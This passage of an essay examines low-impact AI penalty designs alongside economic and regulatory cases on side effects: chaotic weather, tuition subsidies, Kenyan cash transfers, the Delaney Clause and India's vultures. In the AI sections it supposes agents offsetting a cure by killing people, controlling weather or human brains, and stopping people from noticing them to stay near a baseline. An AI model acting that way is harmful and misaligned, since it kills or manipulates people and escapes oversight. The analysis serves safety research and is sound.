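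They also describe deflecting an asteroid with a laser aimed by two AIs, one supplying the horizontal coordinate and the other the vertical. Each AI cares only about worlds in which the other is off. In those worlds the laser misses anyway, so giving the right coordinate has little impact. In fact both are on, so the laser hits. The method fails if the AIs can move around and notice each other.

### A storm with a 10% chance

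Suppose a storm has a 10% chance of hitting a town next month. Turning on the AI disturbs the air just enough to reshuffle next month's weather, so that the storm has a separate 10% chance of hitting. The chance that it hits in exactly one of the two worlds is

0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18.

The AI therefore changes whether the storm hits 18% of the time. Yet R = |0.1 − 0.1| = 0.

The 18% refers to realized change, the difference an action actually makes to outcomes, while R measures predictable change, the difference the action makes to their probabilities. A rule against predictable change needs only a small tolerance, but a rule against realized change would need a very large one to permit any action. For example, half the time, an action would change whether a storm with a 50% chance occurs.

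Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, agree that only predictable effects should count. They point out that lifting a finger may change the weather and eventually delay a conception by seconds, so that a different person is born. (Moral philosophers have used similar facts to argue that a ban on doing harm would forbid almost everything.) But one of their example formulas averages the distance between the actual and baseline states. If the weather in the two worlds is independent, that formula gives 0.18 for the storm. To ignore chaos, it would have to average each state first and then compare the averages, which would give zero.

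Predictability also depends on the predictor. An AI that could calculate next month's weather exactly would give the storm a probability of 0 or 1 in each world. R would then be 1 in the 18% of cases where the worlds differ. With thousands of weather variables on the list, at least one would almost certainly differ, so R would be 1 for every plan, and the penalty would again no longer affect the AI's choices. A limit like the one Lorenz proposed would prevent this for weather more than a few weeks ahead. Armstrong and Levinstein note that the AI's inability to predict chaotic systems helps their approach, because it separates accidental effects from deliberate ones.

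### Unknown victims and steered storms

One objection is that a rule about predictable change seems to excuse harm whenever nobody knows who will suffer it. For example, the AI's factory might release a poison that will kill an extra 1,000 people in a city of a million, with nobody able to tell which ones. Each resident's chance of dying rises by only 0.001, so if the list has a separate variable for each resident's survival, R is 0.001. But if the list has a variable for total deaths, R is about 0.99. If deaths in a normal year follow a bell-shaped distribution with a mean of about 8,000 and a standard deviation of 200, the poison raises the chance that more than 8,500 people die from about 0.6% to 99.4%.

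The total works less well for smaller harms. If the poison kills 20 people, the chance of more than 8,010 deaths rises from about 48% to 52%, and R is 0.04. A tolerance of 0.05 would let the AI kill about 25 people a year. The same tolerance allows more harm when the variable is noisier, about 1,250 deaths a year in a country where annual deaths vary by 10,000 instead of 200. Armstrong and Levinstein also recognize that many low-impact AIs could have a large impact together. Forty of them in the city, each killing 25 people, would kill 1,000.

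Deliberate use of chaos is easier to catch, because the AI can only steer the storm into the town by making it more likely there. If it raises the chance from 10% to 90%, the variable for that storm gives R = 0.8. The gap for total deaths in the city would be almost as large, 0.79, if the storm would kill 1,000 people there, but only about 0.03 if it would kill 20. If the AI steers the storm from one town to another of the same size, total deaths across both may not change. The list therefore needs both totals, to catch a thinly spread poison, and local variables, to catch a redirected storm.

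Physics alone can't determine which variables belong on the list. Naiff and Goel describe an AI that calculates that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth and will noticeably shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. If the penalty depended on the mass displaced, killing everyone on Earth would be trivial in comparison, so someone has to decide that human deaths matter more.

### Cancelling out a cure

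Suppose the AI's task in the same city is to cure cancer, and the cure would prevent 1,000 deaths a year, reducing expected deaths from 8,000 to 7,000. R for total deaths is again about 0.99, so the AI is penalized as much for the cure as it was for the poison. The AI could bring R back to almost zero by killing 1,000 other people. Undoing the effects of an action to return to the baseline is called offsetting. Using total deaths as a variable penalizes the poisoning but also rewards offsetting.

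Penalizing only increases in total deaths would remove the reward, but the AI could still kill 1,000 people without penalty, because the total would only return to 8,000. Separating cancer deaths from other deaths works better, because killing 1,000 people would raise the other deaths by 1,000, which would show up in R. But the cure has further effects, such as lower hospital income and a larger population, and each counts as a side change until someone exempts it.

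The method from the stock example could cover all those effects at once. The AI would compare the world in which it cured cancer with a world in which it was off and someone else found a cure. Deaths and hospital income fall in both, so the AI gains nothing by reversing either. However, Armstrong and Levinstein want the exempted result to have a reasonable chance of happening without the AI, and the most valuable tasks may be those nobody else could do.

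Another option, discussed by Naiff and Goel, is to compare each action with a baseline of doing nothing *from now on*. Once the cure is in use, deaths are already down to 7,000 in the baseline, so killing 1,000 people counts as a large increase. This fails if the AI chooses the cure and the killings together as a single plan, because the baseline then predates both. Doing nothing can also be dangerous. A self-driving car that stops steering as it enters a bend will crash, so a crash becomes the baseline for judging its next move. Some offsetting is also desirable, such as when a robot opens the front door to fetch groceries and then closes it again.

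### Freezing the world to keep it on course

An AI can also stay close to the baseline by controlling everything that would otherwise respond to its actions. If the penalty counts realized change, the AI has a reason to build machines that manage the weather, so that each storm arrives as it would have without the AI. In the extreme case, it might spread through the galaxy to keep everything close to the baseline, gaining enormous power because of a penalty meant to keep its influence small.

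R removes much of this incentive. The gap for next month's storm is already zero, so controlling the weather can't reduce it. The incentive remains where responses are predictable, especially with people, who notice what an AI does, talk about it and change their plans. Armstrong and Levinstein propose sealing the AI in a box so that nobody can see whether it is on. An AI with more freedom could get the same result by stopping people from noticing or reacting.

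*Low impact versus low side effects* (Armstrong, 2017) gives an extreme example, in which the easiest way for an AI to get close to the baseline might be to take control of everyone's brain. This would change a few variables, such as the amount of metal in people's heads, but the AI could then direct human behaviour to keep everything else close to the baseline. Armstrong's baseline is an ideal world, such as one without cancer or terrible side effects, which the AI may be unable to reach. An AI can always reach a do-nothing baseline by doing nothing. But if it also earns points for its task, it will accept some penalty, and it then has a similar reason to control how people respond.

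Total deaths would not catch this, since nobody has to die. Armstrong suggests that a variable like the average temperature on Venus might. Most people would gladly accept a one-degree rise there in exchange for a cure for cancer, but he argues that it should count as a disaster for a low-impact AI, because only an immensely powerful AI could have caused it. The variables farthest from the AI's task would then count the most, which is the opposite of a cut-off by causal distance. An AI that already controlled the world could also keep Venus at its usual temperature, so Armstrong and Levinstein intend their list of variables to catch the AI before it gets that far.

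## A tuition subsidy and cash transfers in market economies

Markets also spread the effects of an action to people far from it, though more predictably than the weather does. For example, if a programme gives some families money for food, its general-equilibrium effects can include higher food prices for everyone else and higher earnings for farmers outside the programme.

### What a standard trial assumes

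Researchers often test a policy by applying it to a randomly chosen group and comparing them with a control group. This works only if the policy doesn't affect the control group. *Experimenting in Equilibrium* (2019) calls this a "no interference" assumption and gives the example of a medical trial, where giving some patients a new treatment shouldn't affect patients on standard care. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) points out that the assumption is reasonable when the policy reaches few people. A programme that sends a few hundred people to college won't change wages much, but one that sends a large part of the population will probably lower graduates' wages.

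Munro, Wager and Xu (2021), in *Treatment Effects in Market Equilibrium*, split the effect of treating everyone into a direct part, with prices held fixed, and an indirect part that works through prices:

total effect ≈ direct effect + (change in price × effect of price on the outcome)

The price changes until demand equals supply again. Suppose a voucher leads each household to buy 2 kg more maize a week at the current price. For each shilling the price rises, households buy 1 kg less and farmers supply 3 kg more per household, so the gap between demand and supply shrinks by 4 kg. The price therefore has to rise by half a shilling to close the 2 kg gap, which cuts each household's purchases by 0.5 kg. This reduces the voucher's effect from 2 kg (the direct effect) to 1.5 kg (the total effect).

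Now suppose a trial gives the voucher to half the households. The price rises by a quarter of a shilling, which makes both groups buy 0.25 kg less. Households with vouchers therefore buy 1.75 kg more than before, and the others buy 0.25 kg less. The difference between the groups is 2 kg, which is the direct effect alone and includes none of the indirect effect.

This example also shows a problem with using a tolerance. In a market of 10,000 households, a single voucher raises the price by 1/20,000 of a shilling and cuts each household's purchases by 0.05 grams. Any tolerance would permit a change that small, but across the whole market the cuts add up to half a kilogram, a quarter of the voucher's direct effect. As with many low-impact AIs, a tolerance applied to one voucher at a time would permit all 10,000 vouchers.

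A cut-off by causal distance doesn't help either. The voucher changes one household's purchases, those purchases change the price, and the price affects everyone who trades in that market, so a distant family in the market is as many causal links away as the family next door.

### A subsidy that lowers the value of college

Heckman, Lochner and Taber (1998), in *General Equilibrium Treatment Effects*, calculated how much these effects matter for a national tuition subsidy by simulating the US economy of the mid-1980s. In the simulation, people differ in their ability to learn, and they weigh the cost of college against the extra pay. Graduates' pay relative to other workers' depends on how many of each there are, and a tax funds the subsidy.

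A $500 subsidy raises college attendance by 5.3% if wages stay fixed, but by only 0.46% once wages adjust. In the model, about 447 of every 1,000 people attend college without the subsidy, so these increases amount to about 24 and 2 extra students, respectively.

The effect nearly disappears because extra graduates compete for the same jobs. Their pay falls relative to everyone else's, which makes college less worthwhile, and people who expect this don't enrol. If Heckman and colleagues instead assume that people expect current wages to last, the rise in enrolment is at first much closer to the full 5.3%. The long-run result holds under several changes to the model, including one where tuition costs rise with enrolment.

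The strict rule would forbid the subsidy because it changes wages. But wages matter even to someone who cares only about attendance, since the wage change undoes most of the increase in attendance. An agent that assumed every unmentioned variable would stay fixed, as in the proxy from Proposition 2, would overestimate the subsidy's effect more than elevenfold.

In the distillation column, holding the other composition fixed made the target about 35 times harder to move. Here, the target would be about 11 times easier to move if another policy could hold wages fixed, though that policy would have side changes of its own.

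### Who gains and who loses

Because the $500 subsidy has so little effect, Heckman and colleagues used a $5,000 subsidy to examine who gains and who loses. It would bring an extra 236 people in every 1,000 into college if wages stayed fixed, but when wages adjust, about 25 enter and 3 leave. The table shows the changes in lifetime wealth, in 1995 dollars.

| Education without the subsidy → with it | Share of people | Earnings at old tax rate | Higher taxes | Tuition, net of subsidy | Total in money | Total including non-money costs of college |
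|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school → high school | 52.8% | +9,512 | −9,536 | 0 | −24 | −24 |
| High school → college | 2.5% | −4,231 | −9,215 | +14,975 | +1,529 | +1,411 |
| College → high school | 0.3% | −46,711 | −10,428 | +4,120 | −53,019 | −879 |
| College → college | 44.4% | −7,654 | −10,550 | +18,624 | +420 | +420 |

People who would have gone to college anyway save about $18,600 in tuition, but lower pay and higher taxes reduce their net gain to $420. People who never go to college earn about $9,500 more because workers without degrees become scarcer, but their taxes rise by $24 more than their earnings do.

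The strangest group is the 0.3% who leave college because of the tuition subsidy. For them, lower graduate pay and higher taxes must outweigh the cheaper tuition. They lose about $53,000 but avoid effort and other non-financial burdens equivalent to about $52,000, so they end up only slightly worse off.

Whether the subsidy falls within a tolerance depends on which of these columns the tolerance applies to. Over a whole lifetime, about 97% of people end up within $420 of where they started, a small side change by most standards. But the changes in their earnings and taxes are around twenty times as large, so the same policy could easily exceed the tolerance if earnings and taxes were listed as separate variables.

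The subsidy also changes the wages of people whose education it doesn't change. Heckman and colleagues therefore warn against using those people to estimate what would have happened without the subsidy.

These are results from a model, and they depend on its assumptions about how wages respond to the number of graduates.

### Cash in Kenyan villages

*General equilibrium effects of cash transfers* (Egger, Haushofer and colleagues, 2022) measured these effects in an experiment covering 653 villages in Siaya County, a poor rural area of western Kenya. In about half of the villages, the charity GiveDirectly gave around $1,000 to every household that lived under a thatched roof, roughly a third of households. More than 10,500 households received the money, in three payments over eight months. Each household's transfer was about 75% of what such a household spends in a year, and at its peak the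 programme added over 15% to the annual income of the villages that received it.

To see how the money affected everyone else, Egger and colleagues first randomly assigned groups of neighbouring villages, usually 10 to 15 at a time, to high or low intensity. They then randomly chose two thirds of the villages in each high-intensity group to receive cash, and one third in each low-intensity group. Some villages without cash therefore had many recipients nearby and others had few, and comparing them shows the effect of the neighbours' money.

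The results for local businesses show why this was necessary. A simple comparison of villages with and without cash found almost no difference in business revenue (about $10 a year per household, in the wrong direction). But after accounting for all the cash that arrived within two kilometres, the programme had raised revenue by $357 per household in villages with cash and by $244 in villages without it. Shoppers don't stop at village boundaries, so the control group had gained as well. (These amounts adjust for Kenya's lower prices. On the same scale, the transfer was worth about $1,870.)

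About 18 months after the transfers began, neighbouring households that had received nothing were spending $334 a year (13%) more than they otherwise would have. Recipients were spending $338 more, although they had probably spent much of their money before the survey. Most of the gain in the neighbours' measured income came from wages. They weren't borrowing, running down their savings or living on gifts from recipients.

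Prices rose by 0.1% on average, and by less than 1% even when the most cash was arriving. Surveyors recorded the prices of 70 products every month in 61 markets.

Egger and colleagues also estimated the local multiplier, the total increase in local output for each dollar given. They got 2.5 by adding up spending and 2.3 by adding up incomes. The average has a standard error of 1.38, so the true figure could easily be 1 or 4.

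A multiplier above 1 is possible because one person's spending is another's income. Recipients spent about 76 cents of each dollar on local goods and services. If the people who received those 76 cents did the same, and so on, the total would be

0.76 + 0.76² + 0.76³ + … = 0.76 / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 3.2.

In this simple calculation, a cut-off by causal distance that included only the first round of spending would capture 24% of the total. The effect fades slowly with each link, and later rounds reach many people. In the data, households that received no cash accounted for about 80% of the extra household spending counted in the multiplier. Geographic distance would be a better cut-off than the number of links, because Egger and colleagues found that effects on almost every outcome were concentrated within two kilometres.

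### Idle mills and empty shops

Quantities changed in Kenya while prices barely did, unlike in the tuition model, where wages adjusted and the quantity of education barely changed. Egger and colleagues suggest this was because local businesses had slack, meaning their workers and equipment were idle much of the time. The average business outside farming had 1.9 customers an hour, and most had only one worker. A village needs a whole grain mill and someone to run it, even if there is only enough maize to keep them busy for part of the day. When people have more money and bring more maize, the owner can grind it without buying another machine, hiring anyone or charging more.

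They called this explanation speculative, since they had not measured how busy the businesses were. Walker, Shah and colleagues later measured this in the same county and in Nairobi, in *Slack and Economic Development* (2024). Surveyors discreetly watched workers for about an hour at a time. Workers in rural villages spent less than half of that time on anything productive, compared with 85% in Nairobi's markets. About 40% of businesses in rural markets said they could produce 10% more at no extra cost, but only 3% in Nairobi did. The same amount of cash would therefore probably raise prices more in a city, so a tolerance that suits one place may not suit another.

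Walker, Shah and colleagues also built a model of the county's economy in which businesses can only hire whole workers. It gives a smaller multiplier of 1.5, still within the experiment's margin of error, and higher inflation of 1.3%. They argue that the experiment probably understated inflation. When prices rise in one market, shoppers can switch to another, which pushes up prices there too. Part of the increase therefore reached every market in the county, and comparing markets couldn't detect that part.

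### Fewer infant deaths

The largest side change, a fall in child deaths, took years to discover. Walker, Shankar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Cash Transfers Save Lives?*, used a 2023 census of the same villages, with records of more than 100,000 births. In households that received cash, deaths before the age of one fell by 48%, from about 40 per 1,000 births to about 21, and deaths before the age of five fell by 45%.

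The cash reduced infant deaths most when it arrived around the month of the birth, and had essentially no effect when it arrived before the pregnancy began. Women in recipient households worked about half as many hours in late pregnancy and just after giving birth, and hospital deliveries rose by 45%. Cash sent to other villages nearby also seems to have reduced infant deaths among recipients, though this evidence is weaker. Households that received nothing showed no clear effect overall, but there was some sign of one among the poorest. Once the transfers ended, infant mortality returned to the level in other villages.

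Anyone monitoring the programme for changes in general health would have missed these benefits, which were concentrated in a small group of women and babies. The first follow-up survey included a health index for recipients, but it averaged over all adults and showed no significant change.

The deaths fell most in households whose spending rose least over the following year and a half. One likely reason is that rest and medical care take money and time that could otherwise go into earning more. An agent told only to raise spending would therefore have reason to send the cash to other households, where it would save fewer lives. The same problem occurs in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, where an optimizer neglects whatever its objective leaves out.

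### A tolerance of 1%

Suppose GiveDirectly's objective had named only the spending of recipient households, and a rule had limited how much every other variable could change. A zero tolerance, such as the one US law sets for cancer-causing food additives, would have stopped the programme because prices rose by 0.1%. A 1% tolerance would have allowed that rise but narrowly ruled out the 1.3% change in the later model.

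The rise in neighbours' spending is clearly over the 1% limit, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 23%. The 32% rise in business revenue in villages that received no cash and the fall in infant deaths also exceed the limit. If the neighbours' gains are proportional to the cash, which fits the data, keeping them within the limit would mean giving each household about $75 instead of $1,000.

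So the rule would block the programme mainly because its benefits were too large. Restricting the rule to predictable changes, as Armstrong and Levinstein suggest, wouldn't help, because much of the benefit was predictable. Before the experiment, other economists had used a simulation to forecast a multiplier of 1.6 to 1.9 for cash transfers in rural Kenya. Raising the tolerance to 15% would allow the neighbours' gains, but it would also allow a programme that made them 15% poorer.

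A one-sided limit, like the purity specification for a distillation column, would work better. It could forbid a fall in the neighbours' spending or a rise in infant deaths while allowing changes in the other direction. But the harmful direction isn't always obvious. The transfers also caused a temporary 10% increase in the share of women giving birth, and people could reasonably disagree about whether that was good, bad or neither.

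### Why economists often ignore price changes

Another option is to exempt price changes from the rule. Economists distinguish two kinds of side effect on other people. A technological externality affects them directly, as when a factory's smoke dirties a neighbour's laundry. A pecuniary externality affects them only through prices, as when the factory buys so much coal that the neighbour has to pay more for heating. The standard view is that pecuniary externalities do not make an economy less efficient.

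Greenwald and Stiglitz (1986) set out the reasoning in *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets*. Suppose the price of maize rises by one shilling per kilogram in a market that trades 1,000 kg. Buyers lose 1,000 shillings and sellers gain the same amount, so the total is unchanged. People will also buy a little less and grow a little more, but if the price change is small, these adjustments are worth almost nothing, because everyone was already buying or growing up to the point where one more kilogram was worth just what it cost them.

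This exemption would be useful, because almost any agent that buys or sells something affects a price. But the gains and losses cancel only in total. If the sellers own land and the buyers are landless labourers, a price increase moves money from poorer people to richer ones and can do serious harm unless somebody compensates the buyers.

The argument also depends on prices reflecting true costs, and taxes alone can prevent that. Suppose a worker earns $10 an hour and pays $3 of it in tax. If a change in prices leads the worker to take an hour off, the worker loses almost nothing, because the free hour is worth about as much to them as the $7 they would have kept. The government loses $3 that nobody else gains.

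Greenwald and Stiglitz show that imperfect information and missing markets have similar effects, and that these occur in "for practical purposes, all economies". For example, employers who can't tell good applicants from bad ones care about the average quality of the people looking for work. If a change in wages draws better workers into the pool, every employer benefits, including those who had nothing to do with the change, and no loss elsewhere cancels this out. In such an economy, some tax or subsidy could almost always make everyone better off.

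Missing insurance is another important case. Lee and Zeckhauser (1982), in *Pecuniary Externalities Do Matter when Contingent Claims Markets are Incomplete*, imagine two groups who produce different goods and trade them. Each group's good years are the other's bad years. Nobody can buy insurance, so each group protects itself by putting some of its effort into its bad years. If both groups put a little more into their good years, everyone's expected utility would rise from 1.2091 to 1.2106, because extra output in one group's good year lowers the price of its goods just when the other group is poor. No single producer has any reason to do this, because one producer can't noticeably change the price. The gain is tiny, and in a second example everyone does better by taking less risk rather than more.

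The neighbours' gains in Kenya didn't cancel out either. A shopkeeper who is idle for most of an hour would gladly serve another customer at the current price, because the extra sale would bring in more than it costs. Egger and colleagues conclude that most of the extra output came from using existing workers and equipment more fully, and that each dollar of it should count as roughly a dollar of real gain. An exemption for price changes would not have permitted the programme, because total output rose as well. The exemption would also have been unsafe if food prices had risen sharply, because poor households there find it hard to borrow and so have little to fall back on in a bad month.

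## The US ban on any cancer-causing food additive

Since 1958, the Delaney Clause, named after Congressman James Delaney, has forbidden US regulators to approve any food additive that causes cancer in people or animals. Manufacturers add dyes and preservatives to make food look better or last longer, so any effect on cancer is a side change, and the clause sets the tolerance for it at zero. The clause is much narrower than the strict rule, because it covers only one variable and forbids only increases. Even so, regulators have spent decades trying to get around it.

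### How the same words came to forbid more

Under the clause, no additive can be "deemed to be safe if it is found to induce cancer" when people or animals eat it, or in other appropriate tests. Congress later wrote similar clauses for colour additives and animal drugs. Regulators can decide whether a test was sound, but once they accept that an additive caused cancer in a test animal, they have to ban it, no matter how little of it people eat or how useful it is.

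Delaney was reacting to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowing small amounts of Aramite, a carcinogenic pesticide, in food. He told Congress that this had opened a door that "should be slammed shut and locked", according to the federal Ninth Circuit appeals court's ruling in *Les v. Reilly* (1992). Scientists testified that nobody could determine a safe dose of a carcinogen, so Congress didn't ask regulators to find one.

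The clause forbids more substances as scientists test more chemicals. A cosmetics trade group counted four known human carcinogens in 1958 and 37 by 1978, plus more than 500 substances that caused cancer in animals. These figures appear in another appeals court ruling, the D.C. Circuit's *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987). The court also pointed out that tiny amounts of any bottle will pass into the drink inside it. Chemists with sensitive enough instruments would therefore find traces of packaging in every bottled drink.

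Farmers may give livestock a carcinogenic drug if an approved test finds no residue in the meat, so a more sensitive test can change what the law allows. For example, meat containing 5 parts per billion of the drug would pass a test with a detection limit of 50 parts per billion but fail one with a limit of 1. The Justice Department (1995) advised that once a test detects a carcinogenic residue, the FDA cannot call the meat free of residue, even if the risk is insignificant.

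### Two dyes and a one-in-a-million cut-off

In 1986, the FDA approved two dyes for cosmetics, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, although both had caused cancer in laboratory animals. A panel of government scientists had estimated that a user's lifetime cancer risk was at most one in 19 billion for the orange dye and one in nine million for the red one. The FDA argued that it could ignore any risk below one in a million. A person runs about that risk by eating, every 250 days, one peanut containing the permitted level of aflatoxin, a mould toxin. Spending 17 hours a year in Denver instead of Washington carries a similar risk, because Denver's altitude exposes people to more cosmic radiation.

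Public Citizen, a consumer group, challenged the approvals and won. The D.C. Circuit agreed that the risks were trivial but ruled, "with some reluctance", that Congress had allowed no exception. Legislators had heard experts propose an exception much like the FDA's and had rejected it.

The judges also explained how the clause could make people less safe. If a company cannot use a carcinogenic dye with a risk of one in 20 million, it may switch to a dye that is toxic in some other way and has a risk of one in 10 million. The law allows this because its zero-tolerance rule applies only to carcinogens.

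As with the factory's poison, whether the risks were trivial depends partly on whether one looks at each person or the whole population. If all 240 million Americans of the time had used both dyes at the worst-case risk, the orange dye would probably have caused no cancers and the red dye about 27 over their lifetimes. A dye at the FDA's cut-off would have caused 240.

### From zero to "reasonable certainty"

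The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates pesticides, made the same argument and also lost. In 1988, it listed benomyl and three other pesticides as carcinogens but kept allowing their residues in processed food because it considered the risk negligible.

The clause applied to a pesticide only if processing concentrated it above the level allowed in the raw crop. For example, if grapes with 10 parts per million of a pesticide lose three quarters of their weight as they dry, the raisins can contain 40 parts per million. The EPA cited the National Academies' 1987 report *Regulating Pesticides in Food*, which suggested that whether a pesticide concentrates during processing has little to do with its cancer risk. The law could therefore ban one pesticide and allow a more dangerous one that did not concentrate. The Ninth Circuit replied that only Congress could change the law.

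The Supreme Court let the ruling stand. EPA officials said that at least 32 pesticides might now be illegal, as the *Los Angeles Times* reported in *Zero-Risk Pesticide Policy Is Left Intact by Justices*. The agency's former head, William Reilly, had warned that farmers might replace these pesticides with more harmful ones.

Congress then passed the Food Quality Protection Act, *Public Law 104–170* (1996), which took pesticide residues out of the Delaney Clause. The act set one standard for residues in raw and processed food, requiring a "reasonable certainty that no harm will result from aggregate exposure". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pesticide Legislation*, other food additives stayed under the clause's zero tolerance.

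### Turning a risk into a limit

To set a tolerance, regulators need a unit, a number, a method of measurement and someone to decide. The *Los Angeles Times* (1993) explained that for carcinogenic pesticides, the EPA's unit was the extra chance of getting cancer from 70 years of exposure, and its number was one in a million. The 1996 law doesn't include that number, but *The Nation's New Pesticide Law*, by the environmental campaign group EWG, reports that the congressional committee behind the law endorsed it.

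Nobody can measure a one-in-a-million risk directly, so regulators estimate it from animals given high doses and convert it into an amount that inspectors can measure in food. Suppose tests suggest that eating one milligram of a pesticide per kilogram of body weight every day for life adds a 2% chance of cancer, and that risk is proportional to dose. A one-in-a-million risk then corresponds to 0.00005 milligrams per kilogram, or 0.0035 milligrams a day for someone who weighs 70 kg. If that person eats 100 grams of raisins a day, the raisins can contain at most 0.035 parts per million of the pesticide.

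The 1996 law forbids a limit lower than a practical test can detect. If the test detects nothing below 0.05 parts per million, the EPA has to set the limit at 0.05 or higher. At 0.05, the risk is 1.4 in a million, but the EPA may consider how much of the crop farmers treat. If they treat half of it, the average risk falls to about 0.7 in a million, and the EPA can set the limit at 0.05 as long as it rechecks the estimate periodically. Under this law, a more sensitive test makes stricter limits possible but does not automatically make any food illegal.

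The head of the EPA makes the final decision and can allow more risk than usual. An existing limit can stay in place if the pesticide protects consumers from a greater health risk, or if losing the pesticide would seriously disrupt the food supply. The yearly cancer risk can then be up to ten times the usual maximum, and the lifetime risk up to twice the usual maximum. If the usual yearly maximum is a seventieth of the lifetime one, a pesticide at ten times the yearly maximum would reach the doubled lifetime maximum in 14 years.

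### Red No. 3 under both standards

In January 2025, the FDA withdrew its approval of Red No. 3, a dye that it considered safe and that had been legal in food since 1907. High doses cause thyroid tumours in male rats, though researchers have not found this in female rats, mice, gerbils or dogs. In its *Federal Register* order (2025), the FDA put the highest human exposure at 0.25 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. Male rats showed no related thyroid effects at 35.8 milligrams, about 140 times as much.

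The FDA concluded that the dye met the standard of "reasonable certainty of no harm" but that the Delaney Clause still required a ban. Manufacturers have until 15 January 2027 to stop using the dye in food and 18 January 2028 to stop using it in drugs that people swallow.

Some people who commented on the proposal argued that the clause shouldn't apply because the dye doesn't damage DNA directly. Instead, it raises a hormone that makes the thyroid grow, and the overgrown tissue can then turn into a tumour. The FDA replied that the clause makes no such distinction. The number of causal steps between the dye and cancer would also have been a poor reason for an exemption. The dye is probably safe for people because rodents are much more sensitive to this hormone than humans are. If humans were equally sensitive, the dye could be dangerous through the same number of steps.

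Regulators do use a different cut-off, between an additive and an impurity in it. If a dye as a whole doesn't cause cancer in tests, the FDA can approve it even if it contains a trace of a carcinogen, as it did with Green No. 5. In November 2026, the FDA used the clause to ban methylene chloride, a solvent, from inks for marking fruit and vegetables, as *Food Safety Magazine* reported in *FDA Revokes Authorizations for Certain Chemicals Used in Food Color Additives* (2026). But it refused to use the clause against two solvents for extracting colours from plants such as turmeric, because any residues would be impurities, according to The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 9, 2026* (2026). It withdrew their approval anyway, because the industry had stopped using them. This cut-off depends on how a chemical gets into food, which is a poor guide to how much of it people eat.

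### A thousand small risks

The main objection to a tolerance is that many permitted changes can add up, as they did with the maize vouchers. Suppose regulators permit 1,000 substances, each of which independently adds a one-in-a-million risk of cancer. Someone exposed to all of them has an added risk of

1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0009995,

or almost one in a thousand. In a country of 340 million people, that would mean about 340,000 extra cancers over their lifetimes.

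The D.C. Circuit did a similar calculation to show how small such risks are. A person would need exposure to more than 2,000 of these chemicals to reach a hundredth of the average male smoker's risk. Smoking is so dangerous that this is still a risk of about one in 500. The real total would probably be lower, because regulators use cautious estimates and few people would encounter every substance at the assumed level. Still, a rule that judges substances one at a time doesn't limit how many can be approved.

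Combined exposure can matter even more for harms that have a safe dose. Suppose five pesticides affect the same enzyme, and the body can handle a total of one unit a day. Someone who eats 0.4 units of each per day gets two units, twice the safe dose, even though that amount of any one pesticide would be harmless alone.

The usual response is a cumulative budget, which limits the total instead of each contribution. The 1996 law requires the EPA to add up a person's exposure to each pesticide from food, drinking water and other sources outside work. The EPA must also consider the combined effects of substances that cause harm in the same way. If four of the five pesticides together already use 0.9 of a 1-unit budget, the fifth can add only 0.1 unless the EPA cuts back the others. So whether a new use is acceptable depends on what regulators have already approved.

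This budget would not prevent the one-in-a-thousand case if the 1,000 substances caused cancer in different ways, because each could have its own allowance. A single budget for all cancer risk would cover them, but regulators would have to divide it among farming, packaging, dyes and everything else. Even that budget would not limit an action that does a little harm to each of many variables.

Budgets also take a lot of work to administer. According to the EPA, the law gave it ten years to reassess every existing pesticide limit. To do this, it needs to know what people eat, what is in their water, how they use pesticides at home and which pesticides act in the same way. For harms that have a safe dose, it also has to add a tenfold safety margin for children unless reliable data support a different one. If it relies on measured residues, it has to collect new data within five years. Weinstein,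 Holmstead and colleagues (1998), in *The Food Quality Protection Act*, examined the challenges this created for regulators soon after the law passed. A budget shared by many low-impact AIs would need similar records, covering every AI that could affect the same variable.

### The case for zero

A zero tolerance avoids most of this work. One sound test showing that an additive causes cancer is enough to ban it, and nobody has to estimate how much of it people eat or what else they are exposed to. The D.C. Circuit noted that even the FDA's exemption for tiny risks created work, because the agency had to do a risk assessment on top of the animal tests.

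A limit of zero is also harder to loosen. Once regulators accept a risk of one in a million, a company can argue that two in a million is hardly different, and the 1996 law already allows a doubling in some cases. Delaney saw the approval of Aramite as the first step toward looser limits. The Cato Institute's *Stretching Delaney Till It Breaks* describes how the FDA moved from "no risk" to "minimal risk" in 1985 although Congress had not changed the law.

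But people can also stretch the definitions in a zero-tolerance rule. After Public Citizen sued, the FDA argued that a dye could cause cancer in laboratory animals without "inducing cancer" in the legal sense. The judges rejected this argument, but the distinction between additives and impurities remains.

The clause also depends on exemptions for ordinary food. The cosmetics trade group listed vitamins C and D, calcium and protein among the substances found to cause cancer in animals. Congress avoided banning such substances by excluding those "generally recognized" as safe from its definition of a food additive. Dyes have no such exemption, but they are easier to give up. Delaney said they had "no value at all, except so-called eye appeal".

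A simple rule also does not guarantee quick enforcement. In 1990, the FDA banned Red No. 3 from cosmetics because it caused tumours in rats. It did not withdraw approval for food until 2025, after campaign groups petitioned it to.

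## A cattle painkiller, India's vultures and human deaths

The Delaney Clause specifies which side change US regulators must look for, but nobody was looking for the most important side change when Indian farmers began giving their cattle a cheap painkiller in the 1990s. Within a few years, the drug had killed most of the country's vultures. Two economists estimate that losing the vultures then caused more than 100,000 extra human deaths a year. Those deaths are several causal links away from the painkiller, so the case is a good test of whether an agent can safely ignore distant effects.

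### How the drug reached the vultures

India may once have had more than 50 million vultures. They eat only carrion and can strip a cow to its bones within 40 minutes. Hindus don't eat cows and Muslims don't eat animals that died naturally, so farmers relied on vultures to clear away dead cattle, as Frank and Sudarshan explain in *The Social Costs of Keystone Species Collapse* (2024).

The painkiller, diclofenac, had been available for people since 1973. When its patent expired in the early 1990s, Indian companies began selling cheap versions, and by 1994 farmers were using it on livestock. The white-backed vulture had been one of India's most common vultures. According to *The Population Decline of Gyps Vultures in India and Nepal Has Slowed*, repeated counts along roads showed that by 2007 only one was left for every thousand there had been in the early 1990s.

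*Switching Drugs for Livestock May Help Save Critically Endangered Asian Vultures* (Gross, 2006) describes how researchers looked for infectious disease, pesticide poisoning and starvation before a team found in 2004 that diclofenac was killing the vultures. Vultures that eat tissue from an animal recently treated with the drug die of kidney failure within days.

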